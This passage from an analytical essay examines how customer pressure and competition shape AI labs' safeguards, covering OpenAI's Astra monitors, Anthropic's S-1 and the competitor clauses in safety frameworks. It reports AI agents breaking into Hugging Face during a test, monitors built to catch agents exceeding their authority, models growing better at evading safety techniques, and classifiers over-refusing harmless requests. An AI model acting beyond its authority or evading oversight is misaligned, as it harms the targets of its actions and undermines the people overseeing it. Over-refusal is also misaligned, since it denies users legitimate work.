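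OpenAI also warned all other users that safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The terms were worse for businesses building on the API than for OpenAI's own users. If a monitor paused a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user might be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task would stop, so a company whose product runs unattended overnight could find the work undone in the morning.

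The first step of the argument holds in this case, since OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow customers down, but the last step fails because OpenAI imposed them anyway. Its agents had just embarrassed the company by breaking into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for a week. It then paused new model training for two weeks. Another such accident could have harmed OpenAI much more than complaints from some impatient customers.

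Customers may also want some of these checks. The monitors screen for agents that exceed their authority, and a business does not want an AI agent to delete its files or attack its suppliers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay for this kind of safety.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, only two days after the warning and less than a month after it first announced the slowdown. Most customers got nearly everything they wanted, because few of them need to attack hardened systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI paid for part of the extra safety itself by running the new monitoring on every task in which Astra used tools, at what it called a significant computing cost.

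There is no sign that the warnings drove customers away. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because Astra was so good. If he is right, a lab with an excellent model can inconvenience its customers quite a lot and still gain business. The pressure to loosen safeguards would then be greatest on a lab whose model is only slightly better than the alternatives.

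### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it published before selling shares, covers the same conflict from the company's side. Nearly a third of its 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common. Companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something could reduce sales does not mean it has.

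Anthropic also has financial reasons to keep safeguards, even if customers dislike them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

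Other warnings are about losing business. Mowshowitz notes that the filing discusses the problems with Fable's data-storage terms. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to develop better ones faster. On that reading, a safeguard that slowed this research would make Anthropic less competitive even if no customer noticed it.

Anthropic has kept at least one restriction despite losing a large customer over it. It refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic was still fighting the dispute in court when it filed its S-1, which warns that other customers could delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Losing revenue evidently doesn't always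 make a lab drop a restriction, particularly one that is central to its public identity.

Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to change what Anthropic withholds. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to the cover pages of its registration statement, a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This structure protects the company from impatient investors, but impatient customers can still take their business elsewhere.

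### Slowing down alone

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models on its own, and thinks a slowdown is worthwhile only if it covers the whole industry. In July, 1,134 employees of the leading labs had signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

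Customers help explain why a lab might want an industry-wide rule but refuse to act first. If Anthropic delays a model by three months, customers who want better performance can go to OpenAI. If every lab delays, no competitor can offer that improvement, so Anthropic would lose far less business and would no longer be the obvious target for complaints. But customers who could not avoid the rule by switching would shift some of their pressure from the labs to the politicians who have to maintain it.

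### When a rival releases a similar model

The leading labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections they will apply when a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. Several have included a clause about competitors:

- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the other lab.
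- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection. It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
- Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said more generally that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones.

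OpenAI's clause is the most demanding, because it sets conditions that outsiders can at least partly check. Google's leaves the most room for judgement.

A rival's release affects a lab's customers as well as safety, though none of these clauses is about customers. Suppose only one lab has a model that can write advanced exploits, and it withholds that ability. Security firms are annoyed but can't buy it elsewhere. When a rival starts selling the same ability, the firms can leave, so withholding it costs the first lab more revenue. Withholding it also protects the public less, since attackers can use the rival's model too. The lab could then loosen its safeguard for either reason and cite only the reduced protection.

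The safety reason for a competitor clause can be sound, but a lab with sales at stake decides whether a rival's model is comparable. The rival's model might match the lab's on ordinary coding but be far less capable of attacking power grids. Anthropic did not invoke a competitor clause in its September release notes, nor did OpenAI in its account of Astra, so there is little evidence of how strictly the labs would apply one.

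Anthropic has since made a larger change to its policy. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced the company's commitment to pause with goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. That commentary emphasises that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a similar sequence but concedes that the dates cannot show what caused the change. Anthropic's valuation was climbing throughout this period, so any new policy, even a stricter one, would probably have coincided with a higher valuation than the previous policy did.

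### Other explanations for the September changes

Better classifiers explain much of the change. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, and before most customers could complain about false refusals, it had promised to reduce them. The cybersecurity test results are what one would expect if that work succeeded. Customers may have affected how quickly Anthropic made the changes and which ones it made first, even if it would have made them anyway.

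Competition is largely part of the same explanation, because a complaint matters more when the customer has a good alternative. By September, Anthropic's customers were about to get one in Astra. Anthropic had loosened the biology classifier almost four weeks before the two labs' same-day announcements, so the shared date is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 was a response to Astra.

Anthropic was also preparing its share offering. A company about to sell shares wants happy customers and fast growth, but it wants to avoid a disaster at least as much. OpenAI, which was at an earlier stage of preparing an offering, sounded more cautious than before. A share offering could therefore lead a lab to withhold either more or less, so it explains little unless one also knows what the lab's investors fear most.

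The government's influence is clearer. In July it led Anthropic to adopt the stricter cybersecurity classifier, against customers' wishes. Customers had little to bargain with then, because Anthropic could not sell them Fable until the government agreed. Once the model was back on sale, Anthropic took two months to loosen the cybersecurity safeguards again.

Anthropic's choices about which blocks to loosen don't show whether it was responding to revenue or risk either. It eased the blocks on medical questions and routine security work, where the danger was relatively low and the blocks annoyed many customers. It kept the blocks on virology and exploits, which are more dangerous and affect fewer customers. A lab that cared only about revenue and a lab that weighed every risk carefully might both have made these choices. They would differ over a capability that was both very dangerous and very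 popular, but neither Fable's biology blocks nor Astra's cybersecurity limits involved such a capability.
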